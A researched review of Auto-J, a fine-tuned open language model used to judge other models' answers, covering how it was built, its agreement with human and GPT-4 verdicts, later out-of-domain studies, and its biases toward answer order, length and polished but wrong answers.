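# How reliable is Auto-J as a judge of language models? The critical evidence

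## What Auto-J is and how its authors tested it

Auto-J is a language model that assesses the answers of other language models. Junlong Li of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and five colleagues released the 13-billion-parameter model as a free download in October 2023. Auto-J can compare two answers to a user's query, listing the differences that matter and naming the better answer or declaring a tie. It can also critique a single answer and score it from 1 to 10. In the team's tests, it matched human preferences more often than any rival except GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It often did poorly when later researchers tested it on unfamiliar tasks, misleadingly polished answers and questions with objectively correct answers.

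An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate answers to queries. A *prompted judge* is a general model prompted to act as a judge, with no training for the task. A *fine-tuned judge*, such as Auto-J, is a general model trained further on examples of judgments. Both kinds can do *pairwise comparison*, choosing the better of two answers to a query (sometimes with ties allowed), and *single-response rating*, scoring one answer on its own. The usual measure of success is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human label.

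### Why researchers wanted open judges

Human judgment of chatbot answers is slow and expensive, and by mid-2023 GPT-4 looked like a workable substitute. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on first-turn questions, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties lowered these figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. The figures with ties are a better comparison for Auto-J, because its authors also counted ties.

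Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Prometheus* introduced a rival open judge in the same month as Auto-J, listed three drawbacks of using GPT-4 as an evaluator: outsiders could not inspect the model, OpenAI could change it without notice, and it was expensive. They estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000.

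Evidence supported the worry about changing behavior. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, partly because the June version had stopped working through the steps and called almost every number composite. They did not test GPT-4 as a judge. Still, a laboratory that used GPT-4 to score one model in March and another in June could not be sure that the same judge had produced both scores, as it could with a downloadable judge, which stays fixed.

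### How the team built it

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) first sorted what people ask of chatbots into 58 scenarios, such as planning an event, correcting code or summarizing a text. To describe a good answer in each scenario, they wrote 332 criteria by hand. A good plan should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, while general criteria such as accuracy and completeness apply to many scenarios. The planning criteria also encourage headings, bullet points and tables, and a general criterion called "information richness" encourages detail. A judge that learned to apply these criteria too broadly would be prone to *length bias*, a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality.

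The queries and answers came mostly from public preference datasets, in which each query has two model answers and a human label (first better, second better or tie). The largest source was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote on the answers. The team kept only the first turn of English conversations. A classifier then assigned queries to scenarios. It was right on about 73% of held-out queries, so the scenario labels are rough.

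GPT-4 wrote the judgments. Given the scenario's criteria, it explained how the two answers in each pair differed and gave a verdict. The team discarded every comparison whose verdict contradicted the human label and kept at most 100 pairs per scenario, which left 3,436 pairwise judgments. Each remaining verdict therefore matches a human label, but the reasoning comes from GPT-4 alone. The comparisons discarded for disagreement were probably among the harder ones. Coverage is also uneven. The conference version of *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists at least 19 scenarios with the full 100 pairs, but only two pairs for summarizing notes and one for simplifying code.

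GPT-4 alone produced the 960 single-response judgments. It criticized each answer twice, once with the criteria and once without, then merged the two critiques and added a score. Its instructions were to write only about shortcomings, which may be why 926 of the 960 scores were below 7.

Finally, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, on both sets together, with each pair shown in both orders. They left the criteria out of the input because early versions that received the criteria tended to paraphrase them instead of judging the answer. The model had to learn the criteria indirectly, from the judgments it was trained to reproduce. Users of Auto-J do not need to write a rubric, whereas Prometheus, by Kim and colleagues, takes a rubric and a reference answer from the user.

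### The pairwise test

The main test has 1,392 pairs, 24 for each scenario. Most come from the same collection as the training data, minus the pairs already used. Where a scenario had too few, the team generated new answers and labeled them by hand. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and earned credit only if it gave the correct verdict both times. The rule guards against *position bias*, a tendency for the order of the answers to influence the verdict. (The related *consistency rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict survives the swap.)

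This rule changes what counts as a poor score. A judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie", and picks at random again after the swap, is right both times with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. A judge that always says "first" scores zero, because it chooses the other answer after the swap. An arbitrary judge can score higher if the swap doesn't change its verdict. One that always says "tie" scores 26.8%, because 373 of the 1,392 human labels are ties. One that always prefers the answer whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet would be right on about half of the 1,019 pairs with a winner, which is 36.6% of all pairs.

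| Judge or strategy | Credit under the both-orders rule |
|---|---|
| Fresh random verdict each time | 11.1% |
| Always "tie" | 26.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat (Auto-J before fine-tuning) | 29.8% |
| Arbitrary winner, same in both orders | 36.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 46.1% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 62.3% |

The model scores in the table come from the December 2023 preprint. Those in the conference version differ slightly, at 54.8% for Auto-J and 61.9% for GPT-4. The team's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), attributes small differences of this kind to a change in the code that extracts verdicts from the judges' text.

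Fine-tuning clearly worked, raising the base model's agreement with human verdicts by 25 points and putting a 13-billion-parameter model well ahead of ChatGPT. Agreement was still modest, as Auto-J matched the human verdict in both orders on only 55% of pairs. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, given how often people disagree with each other. The rule is also stricter than that of Zheng and colleagues, who treated a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. Ties may be a particular weakness, since they make up 7% of Auto-J's pairwise training data but 27% of the test.

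With 1,392 pairs, the overall score has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 2.6 points, so the gap to GPT-4 is unlikely to be luck. Each scenario has only 24 pairs and a margin of about 20 points, so its score means very little. Scores for the eight groups of scenarios are also unreliable. On code, Auto-J scores 47.5% in the preprint and 59.2% in the conference version, although its overall score changes by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues also write that Auto-J beats every baseline except GPT-4 in every group, but their table shows ChatGPT ahead on exam questions, 40.3% to 38.9%. This difference is one pair in 72, and it matters only because it shows no advantage for Auto-J on the questions where correctness counts most.

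### What the critiques add to the verdict

Auto-J writes its reasons before its verdict, but this did not raise its score in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. The authors trained a second model on the same pairwise data to output only the final decision. It scored 55.0%, against 54.8% for the full Auto-J in the conference version, a difference of about three pairs. (Auto-J's own score in the preprint was also 55.0%, by coincidence.)

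Li and colleagues fairly conclude that Auto-J can give reasons for its verdicts without losing accuracy, but the same result means that writing the critique did not raise accuracy. The reasons may help a user check a verdict, but their presence is not evidence that the verdict is more likely to be right.

The team ran a similar comparison with a reward model, which gives each answer a number and no explanation. Trained on the same pairs, it scored 54.5%. Four public reward models score between 51% and 54% on GAIR-NLP's leaderboard, although the team searched for the best threshold for calling a tie for each one, which probably raised these scores. Auto-J is far ahead of prompted judges such as ChatGPT, but it leads these five reward models by less than four points.

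### Critiques and ratings, with GPT-4 as grader

In the second test, Auto-J and six other models critiqued 232 answers, four per scenario. GPT-4 and, separately, four graduate students then chose the better critique in each pairing.

| Auto-J's critiques against those of | GPT-4 grading: wins / ties / losses | Humans grading: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 / 2 / 104 | 107 / 41 / 84 |
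| ChatGPT | 171 / 5 / 56 | 117 / 72 / 43 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 196 / 2 / 34 | 114 / 80 / 38 |

Auto-J did better than GPT-4, its teacher, with both kinds of grader. This is less surprising given that Auto-J was trained on critiques GPT-4 produced in three steps, while in the comparison GPT-4 had a single attempt and was prompted with Auto-J's input format.

The humans declared far more ties than GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that Auto-J's critiques have a clearer structure, which may have led GPT-4 to pay less attention to their content. Clear structure is a *superficial feature*, a term that covers length, fluency, formatting and tone, as distinct from correctness and following the instruction. The suggestion is plausible, but the numbers only partly support it. Excluding ties, Auto-J beats ChatGPT in 75% of cases with GPT-4 grading and 73% with humans; against GPT-4 the figures are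 55% and 56%. GPT-4 is much more generous to Auto-J than the humans are only when the opponent is LLaMA-2-13B-chat (85% to 75%). GPT-4's main error, then, was to exaggerate how often there was a clear winner; it was right about which model won more often.

The human verdicts also vary by type of task. In general communication and functional writing, such as advice and job applications, Auto-J's critiques won 62 comparisons with GPT-4's and lost 17. On exam questions, code and language-processing tasks such as translation and data analysis, they won 16 and lost 42. The counts are small, but people tended to prefer GPT-4's critiques where an answer can be plainly wrong.

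The third test examined Auto-J's scores. Two small models each wrote 32 answers to each of 116 queries. For each query, Auto-J and other judges picked the answer they rated highest, and GPT-4 graded the picks on a ten-point scale. Auto-J's picks averaged 8.34 for one model and 7.97 for the other, against 8.25 and 7.66 for the best of the other judges. The reward model from the ablation did about as well as Auto-J, at 8.42 and 7.94. On individual answers, Auto-J's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, which is moderate but higher than any other judge's.

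The correlation is much higher for whole models. The authors had Auto-J score the archived outputs of 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4, and ranked the models by average score. The rank correlation with GPT-4's ordering was 0.97. Averaging over many answers cancels much of the error in single verdicts, and the models differed widely, with win rates against a common reference model from 22% to 96%. The result supports using Auto-J to rank models that differ this much, but it is weaker support for using it to separate close competitors, some of which were several places away from their GPT-4 rank. LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model from which the team made Auto-J, rose the most, from 17th to 10th, though one case is too little to show favoritism.

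GPT-4 wrote the judgments that Auto-J was trained to imitate, and it also supplied the standard for measuring Auto-J in this third test and on the leaderboard. A high score on either shows that Auto-J resembles GPT-4, including wherever GPT-4 is wrong. Only the pairwise test and the human half of the critique test use a standard independent of GPT-4.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Auto-J's despite two shared surnames, gives a reason to take this overlap seriously. The study trained small "student" models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then used the same three models to judge the students. For each pair of judges, it measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. With Mistral-7B as the student, the relative excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but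 was about zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, so the effect is common but not universal. In a follow-up experiment, rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the effect for GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests that style is partly responsible. The students were models that answer questions, and the study did not test Auto-J. For Auto-J, the human grading of critiques suggests that the distortion is limited, but no humans graded the ratings or the leaderboard.

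### Tests close to the training data

The pairwise test avoids the problem of using GPT-4 as a grader, but it is an *in-domain test*, meaning that its items come from the same sources and task types as the training data. Good results on it may not carry over to other material.

The authors addressed part of this in an appendix to the conference version. They retrained Auto-J without eight of the scenarios, one from each group, and tested it on those eight. Agreement was 55.7%, against 56.8% for the full model. When they instead removed all 11 language-processing scenarios, agreement on them was 54.9%, against 57.6%. These small losses are evidence that Auto-J learned more than a separate way of judging each scenario. But the held-out queries still came largely from the same datasets, and the task and format were the same.

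## Tests on data and tasks Auto-J was not trained for

A harder test is to give Auto-J queries and tasks that its own team did not choose. Huang, Bu and colleagues tested Auto-J and three other fine-tuned judges this way in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2025, first posted in 2024). They concluded that such judges cannot replace GPT-4 as general evaluators, and attributed this to fine-tuning, which they said turns the judges into "task-specific classifiers". Their results for Auto-J support the conclusion better than the explanation.

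### Four judges on each other's tests

The team downloaded the four released judges, changed their prompts as little as possible and ran each one on the test sets of all four. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which have 7 billion parameters each, compare pairs of answers. Prometheus rates single answers, and Auto-J does both. A fifth test set, MT-Bench, contains multi-turn conversations. For comparison, the team tested general models, including GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

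| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 / 0.38 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 / 0.39 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 / 0.59 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 / 0.87 | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 / 0.56 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.73 / 0.74 | – |
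| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 / 0.74 | 66.9% |

The Prometheus column gives correlations with the reference scores, first for in-domain items and then for out-of-domain items. GPT-3.5's 42.7% on Auto-J's test matches the figure Li and colleagues reported, so the both-orders rule probably still applied.

Of the four fine-tuned judges, Auto-J did best on the others' test sets. It came second to JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test and second to Prometheus on Prometheus's, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test by about three points. The PandaLM result is the most impressive, because humans labeled those 999 pairs and the queries come from a source that the Auto-J team did not use for training. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier criticism that PandaLM learned only from synthetic data. But Auto-J is also nearly twice PandaLM's size, so broader training data may not fully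 explain its lead.

GPT-4 beat Auto-J on every test, but the margin depends partly on who wrote the labels. GPT-4 led by 3.6 points on the PandaLM test and by 6.5 points on the JudgeLM test, where it had an advantage because it supplied the labels. GPT-4 also supplied the reference scores for the Prometheus test. Auto-J was at a further disadvantage there because it never learned to use the rubrics and reference answers that Prometheus relies on.

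Accuracy also makes Auto-J look somewhat better than it is. Huang and colleagues report F1 scores too, which combine how often a judge is right when it gives a verdict with how many of the cases deserving that verdict it finds. Judging from their figures, they probably averaged F1 over the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On this measure GPT-4 leads Auto-J by 7 points on the PandaLM test (71.5 to 64.1) and by 10 on the JudgeLM test (72.8 to 62.6). Auto-J's extra errors therefore probably fall on the rarer verdict, which is likely the tie, also rare in its training data.

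Auto-J scored 53.6% on its own test set, below GPT-4's 56.9%, a difference of about 46 pairs in 1,392. According to the study's abstract, fine-tuned judges do well on their own test sets, "even surpassing GPT-4", but of the four judges, only Prometheus clearly did so. The gap between Auto-J and GPT-4 was seven points in Li and colleagues' results. It is smaller here mainly because GPT-4 scored lower, possibly because the two teams used different versions of the model.

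DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general model released in December 2024, complicates the case for Auto-J more than GPT-4 does. It matched GPT-4 on the two tests with human labels, despite having no judge-specific training. Its weights can be downloaded, so it offers the same protection against silent changes as Auto-J, and Auto-J has no advantage in reproducibility. Auto-J is still far smaller and cheaper to run.

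Auto-J's worst result in the table is on MT-Bench, where it was 15 points behind GPT-4. It came third of the four fine-tuned judges in accuracy and last in F1. GPT-4's 66.9% is in line with what Zheng and colleagues had measured with ties included, and slightly above the rate at which their human experts agreed with each other, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected. Auto-J probably fell short because its training data contained only the first turn of each conversation. The prompt format was also unfamiliar, since Huang and colleagues had to adapt it to hold several turns.

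### Factuality, toxicity and safety

The next experiments tested narrower judgments than which answer is better. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot invented facts in summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. ToxicChat tests whether it can detect toxic content in chatbot conversations, and SALAD-Bench tests whether it can pick the safer of two answers. The team ran Auto-J once with a prompt rewritten for the task and once with its original, general prompt.

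| Test (accuracy) | Auto-J, adapted prompt | Auto-J, original prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 58.3% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.1% | 53.5% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 63.1% | 64.5% | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 87.4% | 87.7% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| SALAD-Bench | 86.9% | 71.8% | 95.5% | 98.8% |

Auto-J did poorly on HaluEval. On summaries, it barely beat guessing, which would be right about half the time. The method may have contributed. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgment, so the team had Auto-J rate each answer and then searched for the score that best separated good answers from bad ones. But a clear, complete and well-organized answer can earn a high overall rating even if it contains a false statement.

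Auto-J's 87.4% accuracy on ToxicChat is misleading because toxic messages are a small minority of the dataset, so a judge that flags almost nothing can still reach high accuracy. F1 scores are a better comparison. Auto-J's F1 is 52.2, against 82.8 for GPT-4 and 58.1 for Prometheus, even though Prometheus has lower accuracy than Auto-J.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) reported in *JudgeLM* that their fine-tuned judge generalized to ToxicChat, which was outside its training data. Huang and colleagues did not run JudgeLM on ToxicChat, so the two studies don't directly conflict. At most, the earlier result is a reason not to assume that every fine-tuned judge fails on ToxicChat.

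More fundamentally, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4 is far more capable than Auto-J's base model, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, and would probably detect invented facts better whatever training either received. Huang and colleagues did not test the right control, which is LLaMA-2-13B-chat itself, prompted as a judge. GPT-3.5, which had no judge-specific training, did no better than Auto-J on HaluEval's questions. Auto-J may have failed as much from a lack of knowledge as from overfitting.

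### Whether Auto-J follows a changed prompt

Huang and colleagues instead argued from the two Auto-J columns that Auto-J had lost the general ability to understand instructions, since the adapted prompt made little difference. The HaluEval and ToxicChat results fit this reading, as the original prompt did slightly better on all four sets.

On SALAD-Bench, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, a gain that the paper's discussion overlooks. Auto-J evidently can respond to a new instruction, at least when it compares two answers. On the rating tasks, it may not have followed the instruction, or it may have followed it but been unable to give the right rating. Its training input also contained no criteria, so it was not trained to apply criteria from a prompt.

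The team then tried two common ways of improving a model through its prompt. *In-context learning* adds a few worked examples, and *chain-of-thought prompting* tells the model to reason before it answers. The team wrote that the proprietary models improved "by a large margin" while the fine-tuned judges hardly benefited.

The results with worked examples are less clear-cut. The examples lowered Auto-J's accuracy from 77.8% to 76.2% on the JudgeLM test and from 72.2% to 68.4% on the PandaLM test. But GPT-4 fell much further on the PandaLM test, from 75.8% to 64.9%. GPT-3.5 gained six points on that test and lost three on the JudgeLM test. JudgeLM had the largest drop, from 68.2% to 41.1% on the PandaLM test. Auto-J's small losses are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning damaged it, since worked examples also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned as a judge.

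Chain-of-thought prompting gives a better contrast. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on both tests and GPT-4's on the one where the team tried it. The prompt also told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason first, but they kept to their usual output format and wrote no reasoning before the verdict. This is direct evidence of a lost ability to follow instructions, but only in those two judges. The team did not test Auto-J this way, and its standard prompt already asks for reasons before the verdict.

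In a related experiment that bears on Auto-J's design, Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM three times and measured its accuracy on the PandaLM test: without reasoning (72.7%), with the original GPT-4 explanations placed before the scores (70.8%), and with new explanations from OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model (66.5%). On SALAD-Bench, the version without reasoning led by at least ten points. The o1 explanations may have been poor examples of judgment, because the team had given o1 the scores and asked it to justify them. Still, the result agrees with the Auto-J team's ablation, where writing critiques did not help either.

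### The "task-specific classifier" claim

A classifier chooses among fixed labels, such as "first answer better" and "second answer better", and does nothing else. Huang and colleagues argued that a fine-tuned judge is in effect one of these: a model that has fitted the patterns in one dataset and no longer uses the broader abilities of the language model underneath. To test the idea, they trained three models on each of the four judges' datasets:

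- a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that writes its judgment as text
- the same Vicuna model with its text output replaced by a layer that produces only a label or score
- DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about one-twentieth the size, also producing only a label or score

The three models performed about equally on most measures, although the text-writing model should have won easily if judging draws on a large model's ability to reason in words. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's data, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. Their correlations on the Prometheus test were also nearly equal. However, the small model's F1 on the PandaLM test was nine points below the text-writing model's.

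The three models also gave similar verdicts. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 between any two models' predictions was 83 to 85, compared with about 65 between any of them and GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or more with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that all three were classifiers fitted to the same labels. But models trained on the same examples should resemble each other whether they have memorized quirks of the dataset or learned something general about good answers. The agreement shows that the training data matter more than the architecture, but it doesn't establish that the models overfit.

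The experiment's findings apply only partly to Auto-J. On Auto-J's data, the Vicuna model scored 47.6% when it wrote text and 46.8% when it produced only a label, so writing again added almost nothing. The small DeBERTa model scored 31.7%, lower than it would have by choosing winners arbitrarily but consistently. Huang and colleagues suggest that many items exceeded DeBERTa's input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is plausible, but it leaves no small classifier that has matched a language model on this dataset. The released Auto-J scored 53.6%, at least six points above both Vicuna versions. It started from a larger model and accepted 4,096 tokens, twice Vicuna's limit in this experiment. The team did not measure how closely the three models agreed with each other on Auto-J's test.

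The paper's summary table also lists the annotation of Auto-J's training data as "human", although GPT-4 wrote the judgments. The mistake affects none of the scores, but it hides how much Auto-J has in common with JudgeLM and Prometheus, which also learned from GPT-4.

Calling Auto-J a "classifier" is fair in one respect, since its critiques do not make its verdicts more accurate. "Task-specific" is harder to defend, because Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test and improved by 15 points with a new prompt. It does fail on multi-turn conversations and invented facts, and it is weak on misleadingly polished answers, but none of these experiments shows that the model was better at such tasks before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

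### Sending the doubtful cases to GPT-4

An earlier version of the study proposed a remedy, CascadedEval, in which a fine-tuned judge evaluates the cases it is confident about and GPT-4 evaluates the rest. Huang and colleagues left it out of the published version, which lists the lack of a solution among its limitations. CascadedEval is still useful for testing whether Auto-J's errors are predictable.

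The measure of confidence is the entropy of the judge's output. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at step *t*, the average entropy over an output of *T* tokens is

−(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*)

A step where one token is nearly certain adds almost nothing to the sum, while a step where two tokens are equally likely adds log 2, or about 0.69. Low entropy therefore indicates confidence. The entropy of the original model, before fine-tuning, was then subtracted to isolate the confidence that came from learning to judge.

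The confidence measure works to some extent. On the PandaLM test, Auto-J was right on 81.4% of the half it was more confident about, compared with 71.5% of a random half. Sending GPT-4 the half of all cases that Auto-J was less confident about raised the average over four tests from 69.1% to 77.2%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%.

Much of this gain comes from using GPT-4 for half the work. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given an expected score midway between the two judges' scores. The table below adds that midpoint to the reported results.

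| Test | Auto-J alone | Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 72.8% | 85.8% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM test | 77.8% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM test | 72.2% | 74.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J test | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.1% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

Choosing cases by confidence added about three points on average. It helped most on SALAD-Bench and made no difference on the JudgeLM test. On the two tests with human labels, the combination scored slightly higher than GPT-4 alone, which suggests that Auto-J judges well when its confidence is high. However, Auto-J's starting average is probably too low because it uses a SALAD-Bench accuracy of 72.8%. The adapted prompt in the published version reached 86.9%, which would raise the average to 72.6% without GPT-4. CascadedEval also incurs half the cost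 of GPT-4 and depends on a closed model, both of which Auto-J was meant to avoid.

### Other specialized judges

A later study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), has the kind of control that Huang and colleagues lacked, though it did not include Auto-J. It compared five specialized models with Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model prompted to act as a judge. The specialized models did worse on average, and Biskupski and Kleber concluded that such models suit only the tasks they were made for.

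Four of the five were safety filters, which detect harmful content and were not meant as general judges: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. Granite 3 Guardian beat the general model in four of the six categories within its intended use, while ShieldGemma did about as well as guessing. The only close relative of Auto-J was Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus. It supports custom criteria but beat the general model on only one dataset, which concerned personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that the required yes-or-no verdicts and the lack of reference answers put it at a disadvantage. The study is small, with 534 test items and one human annotator, and its result for Prometheus 2 in an unfamiliar format is only indirect evidence about Auto-J.

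In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained new judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training data, although supervised fine-tuning, the method used to train Auto-J, usually produced the smallest drops. Auto-J learned from the answers of models available in 2023, so its published scores may overstate how well it judges the much stronger models in use now.

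## Experiments on answer order, length and polished style

A judge's verdict can also depend on the answers' order, length and presentation, which have little to do with quality. Auto-J's verdicts were fairly stable when the answers swapped places, but length and polish often led it to choose the worse answer. It is less clear whether fine-tuning caused this weakness.

### Answer order

Li and colleagues tried to prevent position bias through the training data. They added a copy of every pairwise example with the two answers swapped, and swapped "Response 1" and "Response 2" in the written judgment to match. Each winner therefore appeared in both positions. This doubled the pairwise data, so they also duplicated the single-response examples to keep the two tasks in balance.

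On the team's own pairwise test, Auto-J gave the same verdict in 83.4% of comparisons when the order of the two answers was swapped. This consistency rate was slightly below GPT-4's 85.9% but well above ChatGPT's 62.4% and the 48.6% of Auto-J's base model before fine-tuning. It is one of Auto-J's best results, although about one verdict in six still changed.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Auto-J matched the human label in both orders on 55.0% of pairs, so on about 28% it gave the same wrong verdict twice. These repeated errors accounted for more of its failures than position bias did.

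In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found much the same on three other tests. Overall, Auto-J gave the same verdict 80.5% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4o and 64.4% for GPT-3.5.

The swapped copies may not explain all of Auto-J's gain in consistency. When Park and colleagues left such copies out of the training data for their own judge, its accuracy fell by up to five points, but its consistency fell clearly on only one of three tests. Auto-J's original examples were also already balanced, with 1,594 wins for the first answer and 1,596 for the second, so they gave the model no reason to favor either position. Li and colleagues did not test Auto-J without the copies, so the rise from 48.6% to 83.4% is the effect of fine-tuning as a whole.

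Auto-J also did well in a more recent test. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, which measures 12 biases. (Five of the researchers also worked on the study by Huang and colleagues.) For each bias, the benchmark takes the pairs that a judge gets right, makes a change that should not matter, and counts how many verdicts become wrong. Moving the better answer from first place to second made 15.5% of Auto-J's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 52.8% for GPT-3.5 and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, a general model released in 2025. However, the test can detect only a preference for the first answer, so a judge that favored the second would look unbiased.

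### Length

The "information richness" criterion, which encourages examples, explanations and citations, could have biased Auto-J toward long answers. The criterion does not apply when the user asks for a short or direct answer, but users rarely say how long an answer should be.

One of Li and colleagues' own examples shows how this might work. A user asks for the best way to grill salmon. The four-sentence answer says to preheat the grill to medium-high, oil and season the fish, cook it skin-side down for 5–7 minutes until it flakes easily with a fork, then flip it and cook for another 3–4 minutes. Auto-J rated this answer 5 out of 10. Its critique faulted the answer for lacking "specific temperatures or cooking times", even though it went on to quote the cooking times. It also faulted the answer for not explaining how to tell when the fish is done, although the fork test does that. The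 critique's other criticisms were that the answer cited no sources, included no questions about the user's grill and did not explain what to do if the fish sticks.

Li and colleagues present the critique as a success, arguing that Auto-J recognized a novice cook and identified the essential concerns. Their argument has some merit, since "medium-high" is vague and a beginner might want to know about sticking. The rating was also not unusually harsh, as 58% of the scores in Auto-J's training data were 4 or lower. A model trained on critiques that list only shortcomings will tend to criticize any answer. One case cannot show length bias. That would require comparing Auto-J's ratings of short and long answers of equal quality.

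Park and colleagues tested judges with EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handmade pairs in which the wrong answer has a feature that could mislead a judge into choosing it. On the 17 pairs about length, each shown in both orders, Auto-J was right in only 4 of 34 judgments (11.8%), compared with 91.2% for GPT-4o and 20.6% for GPT-3.5.

In one of these pairs, the user asks for a quick adventure story containing the words "sailors" and "boat". The shorter story uses both words. The other is more engaging and more than twice as long, but uses neither. Auto-J chose the longer story and wrongly wrote that it "effectively uses the given words".

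Auto-J would fail less often in ordinary use than the 11.8% suggests. Park and colleagues found many of their examples by looking at the errors of six judges, including Auto-J, so the test partly selects for Auto-J's mistakes. For a judge they trained themselves, they estimated that length starts to matter once the bad answer is more than twice as long as the good one. Auto-J's threshold could be different.

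JudgeBiasBench has the most direct measurement. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that humans had labeled and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, while preserving the content as far as possible. They kept only the pairs where a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better answer. On the 291 remaining pairs, the edits turned 73.8% of Auto-J's correct verdicts into wrong ones, the highest rate among the 18 judges tested.

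Auto-J very probably has a strong length bias, although some of these reversals may be reasonable. Shortening an answer can make it less useful, and only a model checked that the original ranking still held. Other reversals are probably noise, because merely adding a statement of gender or race to the better answer reversed 18% to 24% of Auto-J's correct verdicts. Neither effect seems large enough to account for 73.8%, especially as the same length edits reversed only 11.2% of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025.

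### Polished but wrong answers

Length is only one way for a bad answer to look good. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test called LLMBar to see whether judges can look past polish in general. Each of its 419 pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that does not. In 100 "natural" pairs, taken from existing datasets and cleaned up, the wrong answer is not deliberately misleading. The other 319 are adversarial, and come from four methods:

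- **Neighbor** (134 pairs): a weak model answers the instruction, while the wrong answer is a better-written reply to a similar but different instruction.
- **GPTInst** (92): the same idea, but GPT-4 writes the different instruction and ChatGPT answers it.
- **GPTOut** (47): GPT-4 deliberately writes an answer that looks good but is unhelpful or incorrect.
- **Manual** (46): the researchers write the pair themselves.

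Park and colleagues used a variant of the GPTInst method for their own training data. In one pair, the instruction is to list ten ways to conserve energy. The correct answer is a plain list, while the wrong one is a longer, more detailed list of ways to save water.

People find these pairs easy. On a sample of 80, two experts who had not seen the labels agreed with each other 94% of the time.

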